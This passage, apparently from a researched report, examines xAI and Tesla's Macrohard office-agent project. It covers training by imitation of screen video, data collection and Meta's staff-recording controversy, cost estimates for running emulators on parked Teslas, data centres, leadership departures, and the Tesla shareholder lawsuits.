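Imitation alone produced a weak player. It built a crafting table, one of the first things a player needs, about once every five hours, whereas the contractors built more than five an hour. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on videos of the early game and with reinforcement learning that rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent obtained the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, compared with 57% for people.

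Reinforcement learning without imitation made almost no progress. Collecting one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, and according to the paper, a random player's chance of producing them is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Imitation made early successes common enough for reinforcement learning to improve the agent. The same combination could suit an office agent, but an office agent needs to be told which task to do, and nobody could reliably do that with the Minecraft agent.

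### From Minecraft to office software

In 2025, researchers applied the method to ordinary programs. *Watch and Learn* infers actions from consecutive screens in tutorial videos. Its agents can train on the results or look up a relevant tutorial during a task. *VideoAgentTrek* turned 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million steps without anyone labelling the videos by hand. Training on these steps raised a model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a working computer, from 9.3% to 15.8%. Both scores are low by the standards of late 2026.

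The largest published effort is FDM-1, from Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. The company then trained FDM-1 on part of that collection. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), labelling by model costs far less than annotation by people, which makes a collection of this size practical.

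| Project | Recordings with known actions | Video labelled by a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humphreys and colleagues, browser tasks | About 6,300 hours | None |
| Baker and colleagues, Minecraft | 1,962 hours | About 70,000 hours |
| Standard Intelligence, general computer use | 40,000 hours | 11 million hours, partly used for training |

FDM-1 takes in video at 30 frames a second and predicts key presses and mouse movements without writing out any reasoning first. The company showed it making a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and finding a fault in a mock banking app. Its context window holds well over an hour and a half of video, compared with five seconds for Musk's fast system.

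In Standard Intelligence's tests, training on the inferred labels produced better mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, because there were far more inferred labels. For typing and language tasks, the model learned more slowly from the inferred labels, which the company attributes to labeling errors. That is a serious weakness for office work, where typing a wrong digit matters more than moving the mouse awkwardly.

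Public video also has gaps that more hours of footage may not fill. Companies do not post recordings of their accounts departments the way gamers post whole evenings of play. Tutorial makers usually cut out their mistakes, so an agent that learns mainly from tutorials will see few examples of people recovering from mistakes, which it most needs to avoid drifting off course.

### What xAI collected

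Musk has refused to reveal xAI's training method, so what outsiders know about its data comes mostly from a March 2026 Business Insider report, which said Macrohard's training was based on screenshots. According to Standard Intelligence, the usual method for such training is to train a model on screenshots that contractors have annotated, then build practice environments for particular tasks.

xAI did use contractors on a large scale. Digital Today reports that more than 600 outside contractors worked on data collection for Macrohard until the work stopped in February, and that an internal memo mentioned defects. Some other outlets garbled this. AzerNEWS, which also cites Business Insider, has 600 contractors working on a "major data center project". "Data collection" is almost certainly right, since recording and annotating computer work takes many people and fits the rest of the report,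 while building a data centre has little to do with training an office agent.

The number of contractors gives some idea of how much xAI could have collected. If each had recorded 25 hours of work a week, they would have produced 15,000 hours a week and passed Standard Intelligence's 40,000 hours in less than three weeks. This is only an illustration, because there is no public figure for the hours and the contractors may have annotated screenshots instead of recording themselves.

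The format of the data would matter as much as the amount. Screenshots from before and after each click are enough to teach an agent which button to press, but they leave out the pointer's path and the timing, which a system like Tesla's needs to control a mouse continuously. When Macrohard became a joint project with Tesla, Tesla could have used all of the contractors' work if xAI had saved full video and input, but much of it may have been of limited use if xAI had saved only screenshots.

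xAI also hired specialists of its own. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June that the company had been recruiting accountants, finance experts and scientists since the start of the year, before it paused the hiring. Their job was to teach Grok, which in Musk's design is the slow system. An accountant's explanation of why an invoice is wrong would help Grok more than a recording of the accountant's mouse.

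### Recording employees

A company with thousands of office workers could record its own staff. xAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it does this for Macrohard. Meta tried it in 2026, and its experience shows what objections to expect.

In April, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots for training agents, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that this wasn't possible on a work laptop.

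Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 people signed a petition about Meta's recording programme. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, so employees had reason to wonder whether they were training their replacements. International Business Times UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme in June after the backlash and leaks of private staff chats. Accounts conflict on whether any model had trained on the recordings.

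An employee who agrees to be recorded can't consent for everyone whose information appears on the screen. A day's recording might include a colleague's sick note, a customer's bank details and a password. The company could blur such details, but an agent that processes invoices has to learn to read names and account numbers. Replacing the details with invented ones would keep the layout and the task intact, but the software that finds them will sometimes miss one.

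Recording contractors as they perform made-up tasks on a clean computer avoids most of these problems, but the recordings are less realistic because the tasks have clear instructions and no history. Recordings of experienced people handling unusual cases in real accounts would be the most useful to Macrohard, and they are also the hardest to collect without invading someone's privacy.

### What a car fleet can teach

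Tesla did not have this problem with its cars. A car records its camera footage along with the driver's steering and pedal use, so every trip can supply paired observations and actions. Drivers also correct the software for free by taking over when it makes a mistake, which is close to what DAgger requires.

Tesla can contribute methods to the emulator, as Musk expects. Its engineers know how to compress video, train a small network to react quickly, and search a huge collection for rare situations.

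The driving data is much less useful. Footage of a road can teach a network about moving objects and how its own actions change what it sees, which may help with dragging a part in a CAD program or dodging monsters in Diablo. But the footage includes no menus, and the only text is on signs and vehicles. Few actions in an accounting program resemble steering, either.

There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. FDM-1, which learned from screen video, drove a car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data. It also predicted the driver's key presses better than a version not trained on screen video. This suggests that some skill in connecting video to control carries over. But the car only had to go left, right or straight, and the result is weak evidence on whether millions of hours of driving data would help an agent prepare a tax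 return.

Musk accepted a similar point about humanoid robots when Patel said that Tesla could not send out robots that don't work and collect data from them, as it had with cars. He agreed that the fleet of nearly 10 million cars would be hard to duplicate. To make up the difference, he planned an "Optimus Academy" of at least 10,000 robots practising real tasks, plus millions of simulated robots. He would use the real robots to correct for differences between the simulation and the physical world.

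An office agent needs less of this because a virtual machine runs the actual accounting program, so a button works the same way when the agent practices as it does at work. The operator still has to simulate the people around the agent, such as managers and suppliers. Recordings of real work would help with that, but 10 million cars can't provide them.

Grok Bot may be the closest thing SpaceX has to a fleet of office computers. Its agents already work on cloud machines for paying customers, who approve some actions and correct others. If customers allow it, each correction could become a training example of the kind DAgger uses. SpaceX has not disclosed whether it trains the computer-operating model on Grok Bot's records. There will also be fewer corrections to learn from if customers supervise their Bots less closely.

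## Chips, parked cars and data centres

Macrohard needs many computers, and every Tesla carries one that sits idle for most of the day. In Musk's two-part design, each human emulator runs its fast system on a small, cheap machine. All the emulators share Grok, which runs on expensive Nvidia chips in a data centre. The cost therefore depends mostly on how many small machines the plan needs and how often they have to call Grok.

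### Ghori's interview

The idea of using cars became public in January 2026, when Sulaiman Ghori, then an engineer on the Macrohard team, spoke on the Relentless podcast. He said that xAI was already testing emulators as "virtual employees". According to eWeek, they appeared on the company's organisation chart, and colleagues had messaged Ghori several times to ask why one of them, who reported to him, was not in that day.

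xAI eventually wanted a million emulators running at once. "If we want to deploy 1 million human emulators, we need 1 million computers," Ghori said, as quoted in Rude Vulture's *xAI Parts Ways With Developer After Discussing Human Simulations*. He thought many of those computers already existed. There were about four million Teslas in North America, and xAI could pay their owners to lease out the computers while the cars were parked.

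According to a listener's notes on the interview (liamzebedee, 2026, in *Core Ideas*), Ghori reasoned that the cars stand idle 70% to 80% of the time and already have power, cooling and a network connection, so xAI would only have to write software. He also considered the Tesla computer more "capital efficient" than renting from Amazon or Oracle or buying Nvidia hardware, meaning that xAI would get more work for each dollar invested. By his figures, about three million cars would be idle at any moment, three times as many as xAI needed.

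Ghori announced on 19 January that he had left xAI. Because of the timing, many people suspected that he had lost his job because of the interview, but nobody involved has confirmed this. He gave no reason, and neither he, xAI nor Musk answered Business Insider's questions, according to Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*.

### The price of a million emulators

Two months later, Musk wrote that the system would run "very competitively" on Tesla's $650 AI4, with "relatively frugal use" of xAI's Nvidia hardware (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*). He did not say whether the $650 covers only the chip or also its memory and circuit board.

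Grok's share of the cost is harder to estimate. Let *f* be the share of time in which an emulator needs Grok, *k* the number of emulators that one Nvidia chip can serve at the same moment, and *G* the price of that chip with its share of the server and network. The hardware for a million emulators then costs:

total = 1,000,000 × ($650 + *f* × *G* / *k*)

Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has published these values. The table assumes that *G* is $50,000 and *k* is 10, and that the emulators spread their requests evenly over the day.

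| Share of time Grok is needed | Nvidia chips | Cost of Nvidia chips | Total with a million AI4s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | $50 million | $700 million |
| 5% | 5,000 | $250 million | $900 million |
| 20% | 20,000 | $1 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 50% | 50,000 | $2.5 billion | $3.15 billion |
| 100% | 100,000 | $5 billion | $5.65 billion |

If Grok is busy for more than 13% of the time an emulator spends on a job, Grok's hardware costs more than all the AI4s together. An emulator can reach that level with infrequent calls to Grok. In the invoice job, 40 seconds of work needed two calls. If each call takes five seconds, Grok is busy for 10 of the job's 50 seconds, or 20% of the time.

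The result also depends heavily on *k*. If each Nvidia chip could serve only one emulator at a time, the 20% row would show 200,000 chips and a total of $10.65 billion. Uneven demand would raise the cost too, since xAI would need enough chips for the busiest hour of the working day.

Several other costs are missing from the table:

- **Installation.** If power supplies, housing, storage and networking added another $650 per machine, the small machines would cost $1.3 billion.
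- **Electricity.** If each machine drew 250 watts, including cooling, a million would need 250 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $219 million a year, so after three years xAI would have spent as much on electricity as on the AI4s.
- **Somewhere to run the office software.** AI4 was designed to drive a car, and Musk has not said whether it would also run the accounting program. If every emulator needed a virtual machine elsewhere at $20 a month, a million would cost $240 million a year.

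Even with these additions, the machines would cost much less than office workers. A million clerks at $50,000 a year each would cost $50 billion a year. The hardware would probably pay for itself even if an emulator did only a tenth of a clerk's work, as long as checking that work took little of anyone's time.

AI4's advantage over Nvidia's chips is less certain. At the prices assumed here, one Nvidia chip costs as much as 77 AI4s, but it is far more powerful and can run a small model for many emulators at once. If it could serve more than 77 emulators, xAI would do better to run both systems in the data centre. Whether it could depends on the size of Tesla's model, which is not public.

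### Renting a parked car

Many of Ghori's three million idle cars could not take part. Musk promised the system only for cars with the AI4 computer, which Tesla began installing in 2023. Older cars have a weaker computer, HW3. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that shareholders made upgrades for those cars one of their top five questions for Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, but the company skipped it.

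Suppose that half of the four million cars have AI4. If they are idle 75% of the time, about 1.5 million are available at any moment, and two thirds of the owners would have to join to provide a million computers. Fewer cars would be available if they can work only while plugged in, as Rude Vulture describes the plan. If each car were plugged in for ten hours a day, all two million would provide an average of 833,000 computers, or about 167,000 if one owner in five joined.

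Most of those hours would be at night. That suits invoice processing, which can wait, but American customers mostly call service lines during the day. Emulators running in North American cars could answer calls from Asia, though the longer connection would make them slower to react.

Owners would also want to be paid. If xAI installed its own AI4 machines for $1,300 each and ran them around the clock for five years, each would cost about three cents an hour. A car that works ten hours a night replaces 3,650 of those hours a year, so if xAI paid its owner more than $108 a year on top of the electricity, buying its own machines would be cheaper. Household electricity also usually costs more than a data centre's, which leaves even less for the owner. Because AI4 is cheap, a rack of AI4s is a more serious competitor to the cars than the cloud services and Nvidia hardware Ghori compared them with.

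The cars' computers already exist, an advantage this comparison leaves out. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla built 464,391 cars in the third quarter of 2026. A million extra AI4s would be roughly what Tesla needs for half a year of car production. If chips were scarce, parked cars could supply computers that xAI could not buy quickly at any price.

Battery wear is probably a minor problem. At 250 watts, ten hours of work uses 2.5 kilowatt-hours, about 3% of a typical Tesla battery, and a plugged-in car can draw this from the grid. The computer would age much faster than it does from driving alone. An owner who drives for an hour a day uses it for about 365 hours a year, and ten hours of office work a day would add 3,650. If it failed early, the owner would lose the car's self-driving features and want to know who pays for the repair.

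The car also needs a steady connection. If the accounting program runs in a data centre, the car has to receive live video of its screen. At five megabits per second, the video would use 22.5 gigabytes in a ten-hour night and 675 gigabytes in a month, which would be a lot for some home internet plans. Cars parked on the street would have to use a mobile network, and many garages have poor reception.

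An owner who unplugs the car and drives off would interrupt the work, but this should be fairly easy to handle because the fast system has only a five-second memory. If the accounting program and the record of the task are both in a data centre, another car can take over almost at once. If the car runs the accounting program itself, it would have to save its work before another car could take over.

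Security is a harder problem, because a company's payroll data would pass through a computer in a stranger's garage, where the owner could open it up. Encryption protects the data on the way there, but the computer has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed in 2023 that people with physical access to a Tesla self-driving computer could extract protected data from it. Many banks and hospitals would refuse because their rules require them to know where their data is and who can access it. xAI could limit the cars to less sensitive work, such as testing software with made-up data, which was the emulators' original job in Musk's July 2025 plan.

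### Musk's version of the scheme

Musk publicly took up the idea on 12 March 2026, the day after he announced the joint project with Tesla. According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote that the system worked in every Tesla with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving". He added that Tesla would put millions of dedicated units at its Supercharger fast-charging stations, where it had about seven gigawatts of available power.

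The words "for you" in Musk's post suggest a different arrangement from Ghori's. In the interview, Ghori described xAI paying owners and using their cars for its own customers. In Musk's version, the car might do its owner's office work, such as filing expenses overnight. That would avoid most of the security problem, since the data would belong to the car's owner, and xAI would not have to pay anyone. But it would do little to provide the million emulators that xAI wanted for other companies. Musk did not explain the phrase, and he may instead have meant that the car would earn money for its owner.

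The Supercharger units look more practical than the cars. Tesla would control the machines, could lock them up and run them all day, and would not have to negotiate with owners. There would also be enough power, since a million units at 250 watts would use less than 4% of the seven gigawatts. Spread over roughly 8,000 stations, that is 125 units and 31 kilowatts per station, much less than a single car can draw while charging. But Tesla would have to buy the units, build weatherproof, cooled enclosures, and connect every station to a fast network. Ghori had liked the cars because they required no construction. A few large buildings would also be easier to guard and repair than 8,000 car parks.

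Teslarati reported in March that Musk expected the system to be ready for users in about six months, or around September. *Tesla's Digital Optimus*, an article by the car accessories seller Basenor that mentions a Tesla statement of 22 April on the project, gives the same date. There was no public release by the end of September, and the first public demonstration, in December, showed Groktimus playing Diablo IV. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX seems to have offered owners a way to lease out their cars' computers.

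On its October earnings call, Tesla said that its next chip, AI5, has about ten times the computing power of AI4, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). An AI5 might therefore run several emulators at once. But Musk said on 22 November that AI5 would go to the Optimus robot and that cars would stay on AI4. This keeps the fleet uniform, which would make it easier to write software for parked cars, but new cars will not have more powerful computers.

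苏 also reported that Tesla had connected the Cybercab, its robotaxi, to Grok, and hoped people would use the vehicle for work and entertainment as well as transport. This seems to mean passengers working during the ride. A robotaxi is a poor candidate for doing office work itself, because Tesla wants it to carry passengers for as much of the day as possible.

### Colossus and the name on the roof

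Grok, the other half of the system, needs the data centres that xAI built in and around Memphis. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux factory in the city. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Colossus II consists of data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. The two together provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power by spring 2026, roughly the average electricity use of 800,000 American homes.

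In the plan, engineers use the data centres to train models, which takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation for weeks. Once a model is ready, the chips can run it to answer requests from emulators and Grok's other users.

Running Grok for a million emulators would take a fairly small part of this capacity. If each Nvidia chip uses two kilowatts, including cooling, the 20,000 chips in the 20% row of the table would need 40 megawatts, about 4% of the total. If one chip could serve only one emulator at a time, Grok would need 400 megawatts, which Colossus could supply if xAI gave up much of its other work. The small machines would need another 250 megawatts somewhere, about six times as much as Grok would use with 20,000 chips.

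In 2025, xAI painted the name MACROHARD in huge letters on the roof of a Colossus II building. At the end of that year, Musk announced that xAI had bought a third building, called MACROHARDRR, and said it would raise the company's training capacity to almost two gigawatts. The names show how important the project was to Musk, but SpaceX describes Colossus II as part of a cluster for training its AI models in general.

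xAI built the data centres very quickly. SpaceX says that it brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, compared with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison flatters xAI somewhat, since Colossus began with the shell of an existing factory. Ghori gave another reason for the speed: xAI had used temporary permits meant for travelling carnivals. He also said that about 80 mobile generators and large batteries balanced the load, because the power used by a training run can jump by megawatts within milliseconds and disturb the local grid.

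Permanent power has taken longer. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in 2025 that xAI was relying on gas turbines from Solaris. xAI and Solaris had arranged for about 1,140 megawatts. Of these, 240 were for the first Colossus site, and a joint venture would own the rest. Only about 460 megawatts were running or under construction at the time, and Solaris expected to have more than 1,100 in operation by the second quarter of 2027.

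### What SpaceX spends on AI

SpaceX reports capital spending for its whole AI business, most of it on data centres and chips. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from the prospectus, and the third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Period | Capital spending on AI | AI revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | $12.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
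| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

SpaceX spent an average of about $179 million a day on AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more in total than in all of 2025. At that rate, it spends enough to buy a million AI4s in less than four days, and enough to buy the $1.65 billion system in the 20% row in about nine. This further weakens the case for parked cars, since not buying a million small machines would save SpaceX very little compared with what it already spends. It also suggests that a lack of money for hardware has not kept Macrohard from reaching a million emulators.

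SpaceX now rents computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic. EconoTimes attributes the rise in revenue mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also points to computing leases. SpaceX cannot lease out an Nvidia chip that is running Grok for an emulator, so Musk's "relatively frugal use" of Nvidia hardware matters more than it did in March. The more an emulator uses Grok, the more it has to earn to exceed the rent SpaceX could get for the same chips.

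## Leaders, the stall of early 2026 and Tesla's part

SpaceX can easily afford Macrohard's hardware, but in about six weeks in early 2026 the project lost its leaders, many of its engineers and the contractors who collected its data. Musk then announced that it was a joint project with Tesla, whose shareholders were already suing him over xAI.

### Three leaders in a month

Macrohard had several leaders before Pohlen took over. Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls*, which excerpts Business Insider's report of 11 March 2026, says that two of them, whom it does not name, left xAI in February. Briefly places their exits before Pohlen's 16 days in charge. If that order is right, three people who had led Macrohard left within a month.

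Pohlen's 16-day tenure was too short to provide much evidence about the human emulator. But each new leader needs time to learn what the team has built, and may want to change it. According to Briefly, the project had also struggled to scale up, and Musk had criticised its progress.

Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, reviewed Macrohard during this period. Neither company seems to have published the findings or named a successor to Pohlen. Elluswamy, who explained in December how Groktimus works, is the most likely person to be in charge now, at least of the fast system. It is less clear who is responsible for Grok's half, or whether anyone below Musk has authority over both.

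### Business Insider's report and Musk's reply

Business Insider counted nearly two dozen xAI engineers who had said on X or LinkedIn that they worked on Macrohard. Most had left the company or moved to another team in recent months, with more than a dozen departures in the past month. Some later articles reported that more than 20 engineers had left, which the original count doesn't support. The count also misses engineers who never mentioned the project online, and it may overstate the share who left, because people who change jobs are more likely than others to update their profiles.

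According to the report, Macrohard was losing resources as well as staff. xAI had stopped the data collection that employed more than 600 contractors, and Molla mentions an apparent hiring freeze. According to heise online's *Macrohard*, employees heard that some of the project's work and computing capacity would go to Tesla's Autopilot team. That team was already building its own agent, Digital Optimus.

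Musk replied within hours. In the post describing the fast and slow systems, he wrote that "Macrohard or Digital Optimus" was a joint project of the two companies, "coming as part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI", according to Digital Today. *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project 'Macrohard', eyes software disruption* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Firstpost, presented this as the project's unveiling, although its name and goal were nearly seven months old.

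| Question | Business Insider's report | Musk's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is Digital Optimus? | A similar project at Tesla | Another name for Macrohard, and the part that Tesla builds |
| Why is Tesla involved? | xAI's project stalled while Tesla's advanced | Tesla's investment agreement with xAI provides for it |
| What is the state of the work? | Paused data collection, departing engineers | A system that "no other company can yet" match |
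| What happens to xAI's part? | Some of the work and computing capacity go to Tesla | Grok directs Tesla's model |

In both accounts, Tesla is building an agent that controls a computer in real time, and Tesla's role is larger than the one Musk described when he announced Macrohard. Musk did not dispute the departures or the paused data project, so the disagreement is mostly about whether Tesla's role was planned or was an attempt to rescue the project.

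Some earlier evidence supports Musk's account. In January, Ghori had talked about running emulators in Tesla cars, and in February Musk compared the emulator to a self-driving car. But weeks after Tesla invested in January, xAI made Macrohard a division of its own under one of xAI's founders, which is odd if the joint project was already settled when Tesla invested. xAI had also hired hundreds of people to collect data for a method that Tesla did not use. The two accounts are fairly consistent if xAI's version stalled and Musk combined what remained with Tesla's, under an agreement loose enough to allow it.

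Groktimus shows that the SpaceX and Tesla teams were still working on computer control in December, so the articles that said Macrohard was dead in March were wrong or at least premature. It also relies on the technology of Tesla's cars and robots, as one would expect if much of the work had moved to Tesla, but this doesn't prove that it did.

### The founders leave

The trouble at Macrohard was part of a wider exodus from xAI. Eleven people founded the company with Musk, though counts vary because some include him. Six of the eleven had left by the February meeting, Pohlen became the seventh later that month, and two more left in the second week of March, including Guodong Zhang, the head of Imagine. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports nine departures since 2024. About a dozen senior engineers had left too.

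Musk had explained the February departures as part of a planned reorganisation. In March he said that xAI "was not built right first time around", which is harder to reconcile with that explanation because it concedes a serious fault in the original company. He compared the rebuilding to something Tesla had been through, but did not say what was wrong with xAI, or whether the people who left had caused the fault or left because of it.

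He also apologised to talented people xAI had turned down, often without an interview, and said that he and a colleague were going through old applications. This appears to conflict with the reported hiring freeze, but xAI could have stopped hiring for Macrohard while still looking for engineers for other teams. It had just recruited two people from Cursor, for example.

Losing the team's tacit knowledge, such as which training methods it had tried and why they failed, may hurt Macrohard more than losing founders. The loss of founders does not by itself stop a project, especially one that can draw on Tesla's engineers.

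### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla disclosed in January 2026 that it had invested $2 billion in xAI, in a funding round that valued xAI at $230 billion, according to Electrek. The investment bought less than 1% of xAI. When SpaceX took over xAI the next month, Tesla's stake turned into SpaceX shares. Teslarati says regulatory filings cleared the conversion in March.

Tesla ended up with 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, according to SpaceX's prospectus, or one for about every $105 it had invested. At the June listing price of $135 reported by Teslarati, the shares were worth $2.56 billion. That price valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion, so Tesla owned roughly 0.15% of the company.

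The stake has done well financially so far. According to Quartz (2026), Tesla recorded an unrealised gain of $1.005 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, meaning that the shares had risen in value but Tesla had not sold them. The gain was nearly as large as Tesla's net income for the quarter, which was $1.11 billion.

Tesla's 0.15% stake in SpaceX gives it almost no claim on Macrohard's earnings. If the project earned SpaceX $10 billion a year, Tesla's share would be about $15 million, whereas an equal split between the two companies would give it $5 billion. Whether Tesla's shareholders profit from the agent their company is helping to build therefore depends almost entirely on a separate agreement about the project.

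The companies also do other business together. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, and Electrek attributes about $430 million of that to Megapacks, the large batteries that steady the power supply at its data centres. SpaceX bought another $144 million, of which about $131 million went on Cybertrucks at suggested retail prices, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing*. These purchases are easier to judge than a joint project because batteries and trucks, unlike the right to half of Macrohard, have a market price.

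### What the prospectus leaves open

SpaceX told investors in May that it was developing Macrohard "together with Tesla". The project would run on both the most advanced processors available and cheap "next-generation" ones from Tesla. But in the filing's section on conflicts of interest, SpaceX listed Macrohard among projects in "the very early stages". The partners had yet to settle "financial terms, intellectual property rights, and the ultimate term of our collaboration", according to the passage quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*.

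This was more than two months after Musk had said that the project came under Tesla's investment agreement. That agreement had not settled how the companies would share the money, who would own the technology or how long they would work together. SpaceX also gave no timetable for a product. Lawyers write such passages cautiously, and this one also covered Terafab, a chip factory the companies plan to build with Intel's help. But Terafab had a signed "general framework", and SpaceX disclosed nothing similar for Macrohard.

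Ownership may be the hardest term to settle. Grok belongs to SpaceX, and the fast system presumably belongs to Tesla. But if engineers train the two models to work together, neither may be much use alone. If the companies split up after three years, SpaceX would have a planner that can't operate a computer, and Tesla would have a model that can move a mouse but needs instructions. The agreement would have to say whether each company could keep using the other's model, which company keeps the recordings of customers' screens, and which serves the existing customers.

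These terms are awkward to negotiate because Musk runs both companies and owns a different share of each. Invezz's figures imply that he held a little under half of SpaceX before the listing. If he owned 45% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla, his share of $1 billion in Macrohard profit would be $450 million if the money went to SpaceX and $200 million if it went to Tesla. He would gain from every term that favoured SpaceX, even if he believed he was being fair to both.

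Companies usually deal with such conflicts by having independent directors negotiate for each side. That is harder here because Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and Antonio Gracias and Steve Jurvetson were Tesla directors before they joined SpaceX's board. Tesla has other directors who could negotiate for it. Neither company seems to have said whether anyone is negotiating or who the negotiators are.

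### The shareholder suit

Some Tesla shareholders had objected to xAI long before the joint project. Between 24 May and 13 June 2024, three groups sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The lead plaintiffs are two pension funds, the Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island and the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*. Besides the claim about xAI, the plaintiffs allege insider trading and misuse of Tesla's assets, according to the law firm Fenwick.

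These are derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf because its directors will not. Any money or property they win goes to Tesla. The shareholders say that Musk had a duty to Tesla to develop AI there. Instead, they say, he founded a rival, sent it Tesla's engineers and Nvidia chips meant for Tesla, and gave it his own attention. They want the court to make him hand his stake in xAI to Tesla.

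The xAI claim relies on the rule that directors may not take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their company. The classic case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, president of the candy maker Loft, had built up Pepsi-Cola for himself with Loft's money and staff, and the Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft. Courts following that case ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it put the director in conflict with the company.

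A similar order against Musk would involve an enormous sum. If he had owned half of xAI when SpaceX bought it at a $250 billion valuation, the shares he received would have been worth $125 billion, more than 60 times what Tesla invested.

### Did Tesla need xAI?

The joint project matters most to the question about Tesla's line of business. In September 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a proposal for Tesla to license xAI's models for its driver-assistance software, a voice assistant and the Optimus robot, and to share revenue with xAI in return. Fortune (2024) reported that the companies had discussed splitting revenue from the driving software evenly. Musk replied that there was "no need to license anything from xAI", and that xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars.

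Eighteen months later, he announced a product in which xAI's model directs Tesla's. Electrek, which is often harsh about Musk, called this a direct contradiction and "a gift to the shareholders suing Musk". The shareholders can also point to Electrek's *Elon Musk’s xAI tells investors it will build AI for Tesla Optimus* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that xAI executives told investors in January they wanted to build AI for robots like Tesla's.

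The contradiction is weaker than Electrek suggests. Musk was responding to a report about licensing, mainly for cars and robots, and an agent for office work is a different product. His technical point still holds, because the design keeps Grok in a data centre and puts only the fast system on Tesla's chip. Tesla's needs could also have changed in 18 months. Companies in different businesses often build things together, so a joint product does not prove that either could have claimed the other's business as its own.

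The project does undermine the broader idea that Tesla and xAI had little to do with each other. Musk had long presented Tesla to investors as a leader in AI. He then described a single system with two parts, one made by each company, and Tesla could probably have built both if he had founded the Grok team there in 2023. The shareholders still have to show that the opportunity belonged to Tesla in 2023, and events in 2026 are only indirect evidence of that.

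The defence could also argue that Tesla was better off without xAI. SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice Tesla's net income in the second quarter. Tesla's shareholders avoided those losses, and Tesla can still get Grok through a partnership. The shareholders might reply that they also missed owning a business worth $250 billion, and that they never got to choose.

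None of this has had much effect in court yet. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*, Tesla argued at a hearing in October 2025 that the claims belonged in Texas, while Musk and other directors said the plaintiffs "nitpick" his personal behaviour.

### Delaware or Texas

The court accepted the Texas argument. Tesla had announced on 17 April 2024 that it would ask shareholders to approve moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas. The proposal included a new bylaw that required derivative suits to go to Texas courts. All three groups sued between the announcement and the vote. The last sued hours before shareholders approved the move on 13 June.

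Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who had earlier struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, reassigned the case after Musk accused her of bias. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David took over on 2 April 2026 and dismissed the suits on 13 April. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026), David held that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court because a company's bylaws can change. The plaintiffs also knew about the Texas bylaw when they sued, and it took effect before the cases were past their opening stage.

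The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled shareholders to win the vote. David replied that they had not claimed anyone was misled about the bylaw itself. She was also "loath" to weigh Texas law against Delaware's when the shareholders had chosen Texas. She therefore did not rule on whether Musk took an opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

The choice of court could still decide the outcome. Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. In 2025, Tesla used that law to require shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares to bring such a suit. A 3% stake was worth around $50 billion in mid-2026, far beyond the two pension funds' means. The Texas courts would have to decide whether the threshold applies to a suit first filed in 2024. The plaintiffs may still be able to rely on Delaware's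 rules on directors' duties, because David read Delaware's statute as governing which law applies to events before the move, but not which court hears the case.

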